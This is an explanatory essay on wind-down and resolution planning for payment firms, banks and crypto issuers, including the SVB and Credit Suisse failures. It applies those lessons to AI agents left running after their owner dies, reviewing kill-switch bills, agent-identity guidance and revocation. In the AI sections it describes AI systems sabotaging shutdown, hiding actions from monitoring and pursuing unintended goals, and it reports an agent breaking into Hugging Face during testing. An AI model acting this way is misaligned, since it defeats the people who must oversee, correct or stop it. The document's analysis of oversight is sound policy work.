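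Firms also have to send the FCA a monthly report on safeguarding, and most need an annual audit of it. Many firms complained about the cost of the audits, so the FCA exempted any that had not needed to safeguard more than £100,000 at any time in at least 53 weeks. Small payment institutions, a category with lighter duties, can choose whether to join the safeguarding regime. Some firms use insurance to safeguard customers' money, and the policy must pay out once someone certifies that the firm is insolvent, with no other conditions. These firms must make a backup plan at least three months before their policy expires.

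The same reform requires each firm to keep a resolution pack, a set of records to help an insolvency practitioner, the outside professional who takes over a failed firm, return customers' money. The practitioner often knows nothing about the firm, so the pack is meant to show whose money it holds, where the money is and how to return it. Grant Thornton's *Payment firms* blames recent failures mainly on firms that did not know exactly these things.

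The FCA's *CASS 10A Payment services and electronic money* lists the contents of a firm's resolution pack. The pack names every bank that holds customers' money, with account numbers and contact details, and includes the agreements with those banks. If an outside company keeps some of the records or controls some of the money, the pack explains how to get access to the records and transfer the money. It also names the staff who know how the system works and contains the firm's latest comparison of what it owes with what it holds. A master document shows where to find everything else.

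The practitioner must be able to get every document within 48 hours of taking over, and should be able to get the most important ones immediately. Firms must start writing the documents before then. If a change, such as moving the firm's money to another bank, makes one of the main documents materially wrong, the firm has five business days to correct it. If the pack depends on a computer system, the firm should arrange for the system to stay accessible after insolvency. Such an arrangement would have helped the camera trader's brother, who could not unlock her laptop.

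The Payments Association's *UK e-money and payment institutions must comply with new safeguarding rules* describes the resolution pack as separate from the wind-down plan and additional to it. The plan is mainly for managers who are still in charge and can decide when to close, while the pack is for an outsider who arrives after they have lost control. That makes the pack the closer model for an agent whose owner has disappeared. Most respondents to the FCA's consultation agreed that firms should keep a pack, though some worried about the cost. The FCA replied that the pack mostly contains information firms should have anyway, and that the best packs it had seen at other kinds of firm linked directly to the latest records, so nobody had to update a second copy.

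### Solvent exits at small banks

Since October 2025, the PRA has required small banks and building societies in Britain to plan for a solvent exit. While business is normal, each firm prepares a solvent exit analysis, which covers how it would repay or transfer its deposits, what might get in the way, what the exit would cost, who would make the decisions and which indicators would show that it was time to start. If an exit becomes a reasonable prospect, the firm writes a much more detailed execution plan.

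This saves small banks from writing a detailed timetable for an event that may never happen. But managers then have to do much of the work when they are already busy with a struggling bank, so the indicators have to give them enough warning.

A solvent exit works only if the bank can repay its depositors in full. A hypothetical bank has loans worth £330 million and deposits of £300 million. It expects to sell the loans for 5% less than they are worth and to spend £8 million on the exit. The sale would bring in £313.5 million, leaving £5.5 million after costs and repaying depositors. If the bank waited until bad debts had reduced the loans to £315 million, it would still look solvent, because its loans would exceed its deposits by £15 million. But selling them would bring in only about £299 million, and after costs the bank would be almost £9 million short of what it owed depositors.

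A bank that misses its chance to exit while solvent goes into insolvency or resolution. A payment firm's wind-down plan should also prepare for insolvency, so it has to cover more kinds of failure than a bank's solvent exit analysis, even though the payment firm may be much smaller.

### Payment firms and crypto-asset issuers in the European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires payment institutions to safeguard customers' money by separating or insuring it, much as in Britain. It does not require a full wind-down plan. In 2017 the European Banking Authority issued guidelines under which licence applicants should describe how they would complete pending payments and end their contracts if they stopped providing services. In 2023 the European Commission proposed requiring applicants to submit a winding-up plan suited to their size and business.

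The EU's rules for crypto-assets are more demanding. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023 covers companies that issue tokens meant to hold a stable value, tied either to a single currency or to a mixture of assets. A company that issues tokens tied to a mixture of assets must keep a reserve to back them and write two plans. The recovery plan describes what the issuer would do if it no longer met the reserve requirements, such as charging fees for redemptions or limiting how many tokens holders can redeem in a day. The redemption plan describes how holders would get their money if the issuer could not meet its obligations.

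The redemption plan starts when the regulator decides the issuer is unable, or likely to be unable, to meet its obligations, whether or not the issuer's board agrees. The plan must also provide for a temporary administrator, so it addresses in advance who would carry it out. For an agent whose owner may be dead, a plan that outsiders can trigger and carry out is more useful than one that waits for the owner to decide.

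Issuers must send their redemption plan to the regulator within six months of authorisation. The regulator then has 40 working days to demand changes, and the issuer has another 40 to make them. The regulation is less strict for companies that provide certain crypto services, including holding customers' assets and running trading platforms. They must have a plan for winding down in an orderly way without causing their clients undue economic harm, but the article that requires the plan contains no procedure for approving it.

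### Filing a plan and keeping one ready

The FCA's Wind-down Planning Guide does not require firms to write a plan. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Wind-down Planning Guidance* (2017), an official check of the guide's likely effects on business, confirms that firms can follow the guide, use another format or devise their own. In 2020 the FCA said it "highly encouraged" wind-down planning but was not making it mandatory.

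Wind-down planning is less voluntary than it sounds, because firms must hold adequate resources, and the FCA regards paying for an orderly closure as one purpose of those resources. The FCA can ask to see a firm's own assessment. If the wind-down documents don't let the FCA judge whether the firm has enough resources, it may direct the firm to fix them. A firm without a plan could find it hard to show that its resources are adequate.

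Payment firms have less choice, because the FCA tells applicants for authorisation to include a wind-down plan and to review it at least once a year, or when a change in the business could affect how they would close. The law firm Linklaters, in *FCA continues its focus on wind-down plans*, calls the plan a key aspect of an application. The FCA updated its licensing guide in May 2026 to reflect the new safeguarding rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA updates guidance on its role under the Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2026).

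The FCA explicitly requires operators of pensions dashboards, online services that show people all their pensions in one place, to prepare a wind-down plan and keep it up to date. The rule, *Resolution requirements* (2024), is one sentence long. For the plan's contents, the FCA refers firms to the same voluntary guide.

| Document | Who receives it | Does an authority approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wind-down plan of a firm using the FCA's general guide | Normally kept by the firm; the FCA may ask for it | No, the firm's own board does |
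| Wind-down plan of a British payment firm | The FCA, with the licence application | Only as part of the decision on the licence |
| Resolution pack | An insolvency practitioner, or the FCA or Bank of England on request | No |
| Solvent exit analysis of a small British bank | Kept ready for the PRA | No |
| Redemption plan of an EU token issuer | The regulator, within six months of authorisation | The regulator can demand changes |

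Requiring a firm to file its wind-down plan ensures that the plan exists on the filing date and lets the regulator reject it. But a payment firm that writes a plan to get its licence may have twice as many customers and a different bank by the time it fails. Requiring the firm to keep a plan ready without filing it costs the regulator less and lets the firm update the plan as its business changes, but nobody outside the firm may look at it for years. For resolution packs, the FCA partly addresses this by setting deadlines for corrections and requiring a report to the firm's board at least once a year. A firm must also tell the FCA immediately if it fails to maintain its pack, though this depends on the firm noticing the failure and being willing to report it.

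## What happened when institutions with plans failed

Resolution plans did badly in their two most important tests so far. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) filed its first resolution plan in December 2022 and failed on 10 March 2023. Nine days later, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, although they had spent years preparing to handle such a failure differently.

### What Silicon Valley Bank had filed

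SVB served technology and life science companies and the funds that invest in them. In 2021 its assets passed $100 billion, so it had to file a plan under the FDIC's rule for insured banks. Its parent did not have to file a living will, because the group was still below the $250 billion threshold that Congress had set in 2018.

The public section of Silicon Valley Bank's *2022 Covered Insured Depository Institution Resolution Plan* (2022) gave the FDIC several options for handling the bank's failure, which the bank called unlikely. The FDIC could sell the whole bank to one buyer or sell parts of it separately. The bank believed these options would preserve its value and cause little disruption.

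The public section also includes a balance sheet showing that SVB owed its depositors $191.4 billion at the end of 2021. It had $13.7 billion in cash and could borrow about $14.7 billion more through unused borrowing arrangements, so it could have repaid roughly 15% of its deposits before selling any assets. Most of its other assets were securities, including long-term government bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, Zhang reports, more than 90% of the deposits were uninsured, so the customers who held them had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

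### The rescue in March 2023

On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it needed to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses, and depositors rushed to withdraw. On Friday, California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver, which gave the agency control of the bank and its debts. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a new bank it created that day. Customers with uninsured deposits did not yet know how much they would get back.

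By then, depositors were also leaving other banks of a similar size, and on Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank. *Silicon Valley Bank* (Gruenberg, 2023), a letter from the FDIC's chairman to the Treasury Secretary, conveyed his board's unanimous request for a systemic risk exception. The FDIC must normally choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least, but the exception lets it spend more when a failure would endanger the financial system. The Treasury Secretary agreed the same day, and the FDIC protected every deposit at both banks. The Federal Reserve also offered one-year loans to any eligible bank with suitable collateral.

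On Monday, the FDIC moved all of SVB's deposits to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it ran. The FDIC (2023) announced that customers could use their cards and write cheques as before, but that shareholders and some of the bank's lenders would not be protected. On 26 March, First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, bought the bridge bank's deposits and loans. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. In most recent years, all bank failures together had cost it about $1 billion or less.

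Jonathan Gould (2026), the Comptroller of the Currency, guesses that neither SVB nor the FDIC had planned for the way SVB's failure unfolded. But SVB's plan included selling the whole bank to one buyer, and the FDIC eventually did roughly that. The bigger surprise was the protection of uninsured depositors. That was a decision about who should bear the losses, which SVB could not have settled by writing a better plan.

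### Why SVB's plan was little used

*FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), a report by the FDIC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examines how well the agency had prepared for SVB, Signature and First Republic, a third large bank that failed that spring.

| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 10 March 2023 | 12 March 2023 | 1 May 2023 |
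| Assets | $209 billion | $110 billion | $229 billion |
| Resolution plan | First plan, three months old | None; first one due in June 2023 | Third plan, five months old |
| FDIC's final preparations | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days, after 48 days of close monitoring |
| Sold to another bank | After 16 days | After 8 days | The same day |

The FDIC needs about four months for its first review of a plan, so it had not finished reviewing SVB's when the bank failed. FDIC officials told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that the plan lacked important information. According to the GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), as quoted by the inspector general, SVB had not listed potential buyers for the whole bank, explained how it would communicate in a crisis, or said how much cash it would need. These gaps were serious because the plan relied mainly on selling the bank quickly.

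One FDIC division planned for the failure of large banks, and another had long experience of handling failures. The planners did not give the second division access to SVB's plan until 9 March, the day before the bank failed. Its staff told the inspector general that they had known too little about SVB's employees, computer systems and operations, and that this slowed their initial response.

The FDIC had expected far more warning. Its guide, which was still a draft, assumed about six months of close monitoring before a failure and then up to three months of final preparation. Some staff did not know who was the executive lead, the official supposed to direct the resolution, and many fell back on procedures for smaller banks.

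The FDIC caused part of the delay. In November 2018 it suspended the filing requirement while it considered changing the rule, and it did not lift the suspension for banks with at least $100 billion in assets until January 2021. Without this pause, SVB would probably have filed its first plan in 2019 and Signature in 2021. The FDIC would have had time to send SVB's plan back for improvement. The planning team was also short-staffed. It asked for 16 more permanent staff for 2023 and got approval for 11.

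Some preparation was useful. The FDIC had drafted standard legal documents for setting up a bridge bank, and these helped it create two within days. Because the documents were not specific to SVB or Signature, the FDIC could use them even though it had no reviewed plan for either bank.

First Republic may be evidence that practice with plans helps, but the three cases cannot show how much of the difference between it and the other two came from its plan. First Republic had filed two earlier plans, the resolution staff had seen the latest one, and the FDIC sold the bank on the day it failed. The FDIC also had much more time to prepare, because the bank took seven weeks to fail after its depositors began to leave.

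The inspector general concluded that thorough and current plans would have helped the FDIC respond. That seems right, though they would have helped more with the sale and handover than with the run. Depositors left because their money was uninsured and the bank had lost a lot of it. The insolvent British payment firms were short of money too, as they had safeguarded far less than they owed their customers.

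### Credit Suisse

The Swiss authorities could not blame an immature plan. Their regulator, FINMA, had developed a single-point-of-entry strategy for the country's largest banks, in which only the parent company would fail. Zhang reports that FINMA approved Credit Suisse's emergency plans a year before the bank collapsed and called them "effective and ready to implement", although some work on valuing and restructuring the bank remained.

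When customers and investors lost confidence in Credit Suisse in March 2023, the Swiss government, FINMA and the central bank chose a takeover by UBS instead of using the bank's wind-down plan. UBS was reluctant and could demand favourable terms. The central bank supplied $108 billion, and the government agreed to cover about $10 billion of possible losses. The authorities also cancelled $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds, although its shareholders still received something. They gave the shareholders no vote on the takeover and waived competition law. The merged bank's balance sheet was about twice the size of the Swiss economy.

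The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, later found that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the planned resolution. According to Zhang, they chose not to because they feared that losses for shareholders and bondholders would cause trouble elsewhere. They also doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse on its own, even with its finances repaired, and worried about the mechanics of turning its bonds into shares.

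One of the mechanical problems was legal. Travis Hill (2025), then acting chairman of the FDIC, explains in his speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* that American investors held some of the bonds, and that staff at the US securities regulator had warned that converting these bonds would raise legal challenges under American securities law. The plan was supposed to be ready, but it had left this problem unresolved. If part of the debt meant to absorb losses might not be available, the whole strategy is in doubt.

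The Swiss finance minister said afterwards that winding up a bank like Credit Suisse according to the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. Gould quotes this as evidence against living wills. It does weaken the case for them, but the authorities were comparing the plan with a takeover by UBS, a strong Swiss rival, and nobody knows what they would have done if UBS had refused.

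### Zhang's explanation

Zhang argues that resolution plans are flawed in both their purpose and their use. They are meant to deal with the failure of one institution, but a panic threatens many at once. Putting out a fire in one house may save the neighbourhood, he writes, but saving one or two houses won't stop a fire that has already spread to the whole neighbourhood. The measures that calmed past panics covered everyone. In 1933, for example, President Roosevelt closed all the banks and had officials examine them before they reopened, and Congress created deposit insurance.

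The FDIC's own preparations offer some support for this. The FDIC Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the agency had no documented plan for using its emergency takeover powers if several very large financial companies failed at once.

Officials are reluctant to use the plans because they don't want to try something new in a crisis. Zhang summarizes this argument in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation* with the boxer's remark that everyone has a plan until they get punched in the mouth. In the first days, officials cannot tell whether a bank's trouble is limited to that bank or shared by all of them. SVB looked like a special case because it had unusual customers and an exceptional share of uninsured deposits, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds. Wealthy investors were also publicly demanding a rescue, and a failed attempt at an untested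 method might have caused a recession.

Credit Suisse is Zhang's better example. He attributes its trouble to the bank itself, after more than a decade of poor performance, so a plan for a single failing bank should have suited it. The authorities had such a plan and still chose a bailout. But he also writes that SVB's collapse set off the run on Credit Suisse, which weakens the example because officials had reason to fear a wider panic.

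The American case supports Zhang less well. He thinks SVB was an ideal opportunity to use the Dodd–Frank Act's orderly liquidation authority, the FDIC's fallback power to take over a failing financial group. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) explains that this power does not cover insured banks, so the FDIC couldn't have used it for Signature or First Republic, neither of which had a holding company. SVB's parent went through an ordinary bankruptcy. The FDIC could have used the power there if an ordinary bankruptcy would have seriously harmed financial stability, but FDIC officials told GAO that a regional bank's parent generally owns little besides the bank that could endanger the financial system.

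*The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, an opinion article in American Banker, sides with Zhang and argues that the decision not to use the power for SVB created substantial doubt that regulators will ever use it. GAO's account suggests that regulators did not use it because the FDIC already had a familiar way to take over the bank, and taking over the parent as well would not have stopped the run.

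Zhang proposes giving regulators more practice at using living wills. During the 2007–2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes. In the pandemic it launched thirteen in two months, partly because it could copy the earlier ones. Zhang would lower the threshold for living wills from $250 billion to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Some of these would eventually fail, and regulators could use their plans when less was at stake. He admits that Congress is unlikely to agree.

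He also gives the time of day a bank is closed as an example of something a plan could decide in advance. In 1974, the German authorities closed Herstatt Bank before that day's scheduled transactions had settled, so its trading partners lost money. A plan could have named a safer time. This is a modest use for a plan, but it does not require anyone to be brave in a crisis. Timing would also matter when shutting down an AI agent that has taken a customer's payment but not yet placed the order.

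### Other critics and the defenders

Others had criticized living wills before Zhang. Adam Levitin argued in *In Defense of Bailouts* (2011), months after Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, that living wills were unlikely to prevent large failures or help with them. He compared the government to a Ulysses who can always untie himself from the mast when a bailout looks attractive. Nizan Packin opposed the requirement in *The Case Against the Dodd–Frank Act's Living Wills* (2012), and Adriana Robertson's *Blowing Hot Air* (2018) questioned whether it was credible. Stephen Lubben, another law professor, objected to the assumption that a bankruptcy court could handle a failed bank.

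Defenders of living wills put more weight on what happens while a bank is healthy, and argue that a plan can be worthwhile even if nobody uses it in a crisis. David Skeel, in *The New Financial Deal* (2011), suggested that managers who had to set out a bank's whole structure might decide to simplify it. Regulators also gain leverage, because they can reject the plan until the bank makes changes. Monica Burks (2017) described a large bank that streamlined its operations and shrank parts of its business as a result. Richard Herring (2010) had expected boards to take fewer risks once they understood those risks better.

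The measured evidence is limited. GAO examined American regulators' feedback on plans from 2013 to 2023 and found that regulators identified fewer weaknesses over time, with most in the plans from 2013 to 2015. Officials told GAO that the plans had "matured". That may be true, but the count also depends on how strict the regulators were, and banks may simply have learned what their examiners wanted to read.

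Better evidence comes from Gould, an opponent, who complains that the agencies' guidance caused holding companies to reorganise themselves and build the resolution requirements into their permanent structure. He considers this an abuse of guidance, which is not supposed to be binding. If he is right about the facts, the defenders are right that the plans changed the companies and not only their paperwork. Nobody yet knows whether the simpler structures would make a failure less harmful, because none of the eight largest American banks has failed since it filed a plan.

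Zhang doubts the effect is large. Drawing on an earlier GAO study, he reports that in the first years a bank spent between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year on its plan, at a cost of between $500,000 and $105 million. The Federal Reserve had 144 staff reviewing plans in 2015. But after ten years a bank mostly edits its last plan, so being complicated costs it less. Banks have also watched regulators ignore the plans in a real crisis, and he asks why banks should now worry when the same regulators call a plan "not credible".

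Regulators can punish a bank for writing a poor plan without having to use the plan in a crisis, so the sanctions may still work. Wells Fargo produced an acceptable plan within months of its penalty in 2016. But if neither the bank nor the regulator expects to use the plan, both have less reason to care whether it would work.

### Gould's objections

Gould, who has drafted resolution plans for banks and other companies, objects most strongly to the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks. He doubts its legal basis. He also argues that because the FDIC takes over failed banks, it should work out how to do this itself instead of asking the banks. He finds a plan more sensible for a holding company, because its managers would have a real role in a bankruptcy.

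He also argues that the rule lets the FDIC interfere in how healthy banks are run. "The business of banking does not include planning for one's failure," he said. He is rejecting the whole idea of living wills, and the obvious reply is Mervyn King's comparison of them to good housekeeping. When a bank fails badly, as SVB did, other people have to pay.

Gould's practical complaints are harder to dismiss. The largest plans take teams months or years to write, and they are so long that a director or regulator in a hurry could not easily use them. Some banks' triggers for bankruptcy rely on forecasts of the capital and cash the banks would need in a failure. Gould, whom banks hired to check the forecasting models, found that they depended heavily on assumptions and lacked the rigour of other financial models. A bad trigger could send a bank into bankruptcy too early or too late.

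Gould also worries that the plans may have made the FDIC worse at its job. He cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that resolving failed banks has cost at least an extra $45 billion over fifteen years, including $41 billion from new inefficiencies. But that period begins with the financial crisis, several years before banks filed their first plans, and Gould offers no evidence that the plans caused the increase.

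Gould cites the finding that the FDIC was not ready for the 2023 failures as a reason to give up on bank-written plans and work on the FDIC's own abilities instead. The inspector general wanted the FDIC to work on both the plans and its own abilities. SVB had filed only one plan, which the FDIC had not finished reading, so its failure is weak evidence of what a mature plan can do.

For holding companies, Gould would keep the plans that Congress requires but ask for one only every five to ten years. He would also remove the cash and capital forecasts unless regulators can give them a sound basis.

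### From long plans to quick data

Hill, who runs the FDIC, the agency that would have to act, shares much of this scepticism. He concludes from the 2023 failures that bridge banks are expensive. SVB and Signature kept losing deposits after the FDIC took over, and a bank that is losing customers is worth less each day. He wants the FDIC to sell a failed bank over a weekend if it can, and to run it only briefly if it can't.

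Bidders told the FDIC that to buy a bank over a weekend, they needed complete, well-organised records, including recent figures on the bank's cash. A bidder who cannot check the loans will offer less in case some are bad, and the insurance fund pays the difference. Hill therefore stresses the importance of the virtual data room.

In 2023 he had also argued that the list of key employees each plan must contain is less useful than the ability to produce a correct list on the day the bank fails, because people change jobs. Similarly, access to the camera trader's current accounts would help her brother more than a list of passwords she wrote down two years ago.

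The FDIC began to change its approach in April 2025, when it told banks they no longer had to base their plans on a bridge bank or invent a detailed failure scenario. It also stopped judging whether the plans were credible. *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in early June 2026 that Hill wanted to replace long narratives with rapid access to operational data.

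A formal proposal followed on 25 June. It would exempt banks with less than $100 billion in assets and remove more than half of the required content. According to Cleary Gottlieb, banks would no longer write a resolution strategy, estimate what they would be worth in a sale, assess how their failure would affect the economy or publish a public section. The FDIC would check only whether a submission contained the required information, and it expects the paperwork for each submission to fall by about half.

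Some of the remaining requirements are new, and several come from experience in 2023. A bank would have to map its computer systems and identify key employees who also work for another company in the group. It would have to give more detail about its derivatives and similar contracts, because links between a bank's contracts and those of its subsidiaries complicated decisions in 2023. It would also have to state what time each day it stops processing deposits and loan payments, so that the FDIC knows when it can halt or redirect money. Zhang draws a similar lesson from Herstatt.

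The proposal would bring the United States closer to the European arrangement, in which the authority writes the plan. This could help prevent a repeat of the last-minute handover at the FDIC, but it would not guarantee that the authority follows its own plan. FINMA developed the Swiss strategy itself, and the Swiss authorities still set it aside.

On the same day, the board also considered changes to what banks pay for deposit insurance (FDIC, *Board Meeting*, 2026). The FDIC justified lower fees by citing the good health of its insurance fund (Sanneh, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*, 2026). This second proposal includes a "resolution readiness adjustment", which would reward banks that can fill a virtual data room within a set time and that give the FDIC access to the internal systems or service providers holding detailed data about the bank.

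This would reward banks for something the FDIC can observe. It can check whether the records are in the data room by the deadline, whereas a regulator can argue for months about whether a strategy is credible. But a bank can decline the reward, and a badly run bank may care least about a discount for being ready to fail. The planning proposal would also drop the existing expectation that the FDIC test banks' capabilities, even though Hill had spoken in October 2025 of moving towards more such tests.

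The cuts raise other concerns. Zhang wants regulators to practise on smaller banks, and he considers even a $100 billion threshold too high. The inspector general found that Signature had no plan when it failed because of the 2018 pause in filing. The FDIC has now excused every bank currently under the rule from filing in 2027 while it works on the new version. If a bank runs into trouble that year, the agency could have only an old plan, or none if the bank has only recently grown past the threshold.

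Dropping the analysis of obstacles also carries a risk. Banks would describe how they depend on other companies in their group, but they would no longer have to say what might prevent a separation or how they would deal with it, so the FDIC would have to spot such problems itself. The trouble with Credit Suisse's American bondholders was such an obstacle, and accurate records in a data room would not have removed it.

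Comments on the planning proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and the FDIC had apparently not adopted a final rule by late November. A DLA Piper survey of recent banking rules (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*) does not list one. Large holding companies' living wills continue under a separate rule because Congress requires them, though Hill has said the FDIC is looking at reforms there too.

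## What already governs an AI agent whose owner is gone

Banks and payment firms plan for their own end because a regulator requires it, but the camera trader has no such regulator. General law helps a little. After her death, somebody deals with her property and debts, much as a liquidator does for a failed company, but neither can stop an agent they don't know about.

Lawmakers and government agencies have started to write rules about stopping AI systems, and software companies sell tools for controlling what agents can access. Nearly all of these rules and tools are meant for emergencies or for owners who have decided to retire a system.

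### Kill switches in the US Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it is not yet law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

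The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. The company that supplies the model behind the camera trader's agent might have to comply, but the trader would not.

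A covered company would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend a single account, or shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

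Covered incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, and doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A dead owner's agent that carries on as instructed fits none of these. The camera agent, for example, is still pursuing the goal the trader gave it. If it later drifted towards something nobody had intended, and somebody noticed, that might count as a loss of control, because that definition sets no minimum amount of damage.

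The ability to suspend a single account is more useful here. The bill would require companies to have it for any account that posed a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service, and an agent that keeps selling cameras nobody will ship could well do both. But the bill does not require companies to check whether their customers are still alive. Suspending the account would also only stop the agent, so the eleven buyers would still be waiting for their refunds.

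The bill comes closest to an orderly wind-down in its list of gentler measures, which the department would have to consider when writing the detailed rules. A company might slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup. These measures would protect people who rely on a system from losing it suddenly, which is also a large part of a bank plan's purpose.

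Even as an emergency law, the bill may not cover the kind of incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced it. An agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

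A Senate bill to require kill switches in advanced AI models has stalled. On 16 September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling such a model in the United States to build in a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions.

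Another House bill addresses agents nobody knows about. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of the agents on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into the agents they buy and use. The standards would be guidance for other organisations.

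With an inventory, the trader's brother would have known that the agent existed. An inventory would also help a liquidator taking over a company with dozens of agents. But Gottheimer's summary includes no procedure for an agent whose operator has died or dissolved, and a sole trader who sells only to the public would not have to keep an inventory.

### Official guidance on retiring AI systems

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, advises organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and to decide who is responsible for switching off a system that does not perform as intended. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre helped the government with a voluntary code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025. Under the code, an organisation that decommissions a system should securely delete the relevant data and configuration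 details. Both documents are about routine retirement or malfunction and rely on an organisation that is still there to make the decision.

The EU's AI Act is binding, though its duties take effect in stages. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. Organisations that use such systems must assign people to oversee them. An agent that sells second-hand cameras would probably not be high-risk. Member states must also decide how a high-risk system's technical documents will stay available to the authorities if its provider goes bankrupt or closes. This requirement resembles a payment firm's resolution pack, but it applies to the provider and does not settle who should stop any copies still running.

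In January 2026, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central system should track these identities so that the organisation can remove any it no longer needs. Tying an agent to a department is a sensible precaution because a department outlasts any one employee. A supervising agent is a weaker choice unless a person is responsible for the supervisor. None of these arrangements helps much if the organisation dissolves, because nobody is left to review the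 identities.

IMDA also advises organisations to block an agent's actions by default when the people who should approve them cannot be reached. Suppose the camera agent needed the trader's approval for any payment over £50. After her death, it could not buy a £200 lens or refund a £300 camera, but it could still take new orders, because those need no approval. The rule would limit how much money left the shop's bank account, but the number of unhappy customers would keep growing.

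One of IMDA's case studies shows how an agent's authority can expire without anyone revoking it. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. If the director disappeared, the agent would have no authority to pay anyone the following month, even if nobody reported the director missing. But the staff would go unpaid until somebody else issued a new credential.

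None of these laws, bills and guidelines requires an agent's owner to plan how the agent should stop if the owner dies, dissolves or disappears, and none names an authority that would receive such a plan.

### Sponsors inside companies

When an employee leaves a company, the personnel department records the departure, and software notifies the company's other systems, which close that person's accounts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, describes attempts to do the same for agents. A draft extension to SCIM, the standard that carries these updates between systems, would give each agent its own entry, with named owners, so that a company could add and remove agents much as it does employees.

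Some commercial products also treat agents as members of the organisation. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, an agent can have a sponsor, a person who answers for its purpose and decides whether it is still needed. The sponsor doesn't have to be the engineer who maintains the agent. If the sponsor leaves the company, their manager can take over the role.

This is a practical answer to a common problem, and companies can adopt it without waiting for a law. But an agent hasn't quite lost its owner when an employee leaves, because it acts for the company, which can still find another sponsor. If the company dissolves, the manager loses their job too, and the personnel system may shut down before the agents do. Wind-down plans that relied on a parent company had the same weakness. A sole trader has no manager or personnel department.

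A new sponsor also has to know enough about an agent to decide whether to keep it running. A manager who inherits forty agents from a departing engineer may leave them all running rather than risk switching off one that handles invoices. IMDA warns that staff can forget how to do a job by hand once agents have taken it over, which makes an agent even harder to switch off.

### Revocation and deprovisioning

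South distinguishes deprovisioning from revocation, which cancels an agent's current access but leaves its identity in place. Suppose a thief steals the access key of a company's purchasing agent. Revoking the key stops the thief from using it, but the agent still has an account, and suppliers' systems may still list it as a trusted buyer, so anyone who obtains a new key can start buying again. To deprovision the agent, the company deletes its identity, tells every connected system to remove the agent from its access list, and transfers or closes whatever the agent owned. Merely halting the agent leaves both its access and its identity in place.

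Revocation becomes harder when agents delegate work to other agents. If the trader's agent can spend £1,000 a month, it might allow a second agent to spend £200 of this on parts, and the second might allow a third to spend £50 on postage. Narrowing the permission at each step is good practice. If each agent must ask a central server for the narrower permission, the server has a record of it and can cancel it later. But with some newer types of digital permission, an agent can make a narrower copy without contacting anyone. The estate might then revoke the first agent's access while the third continues to spend money on postage.

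South calls this problem largely unsolved. Systems can use a common protocol to notify one another when somebody revokes an agent's access, but systems that do not use the protocol will not be notified. A plan that only requires someone to cancel the agent's password could therefore leave other agents running.

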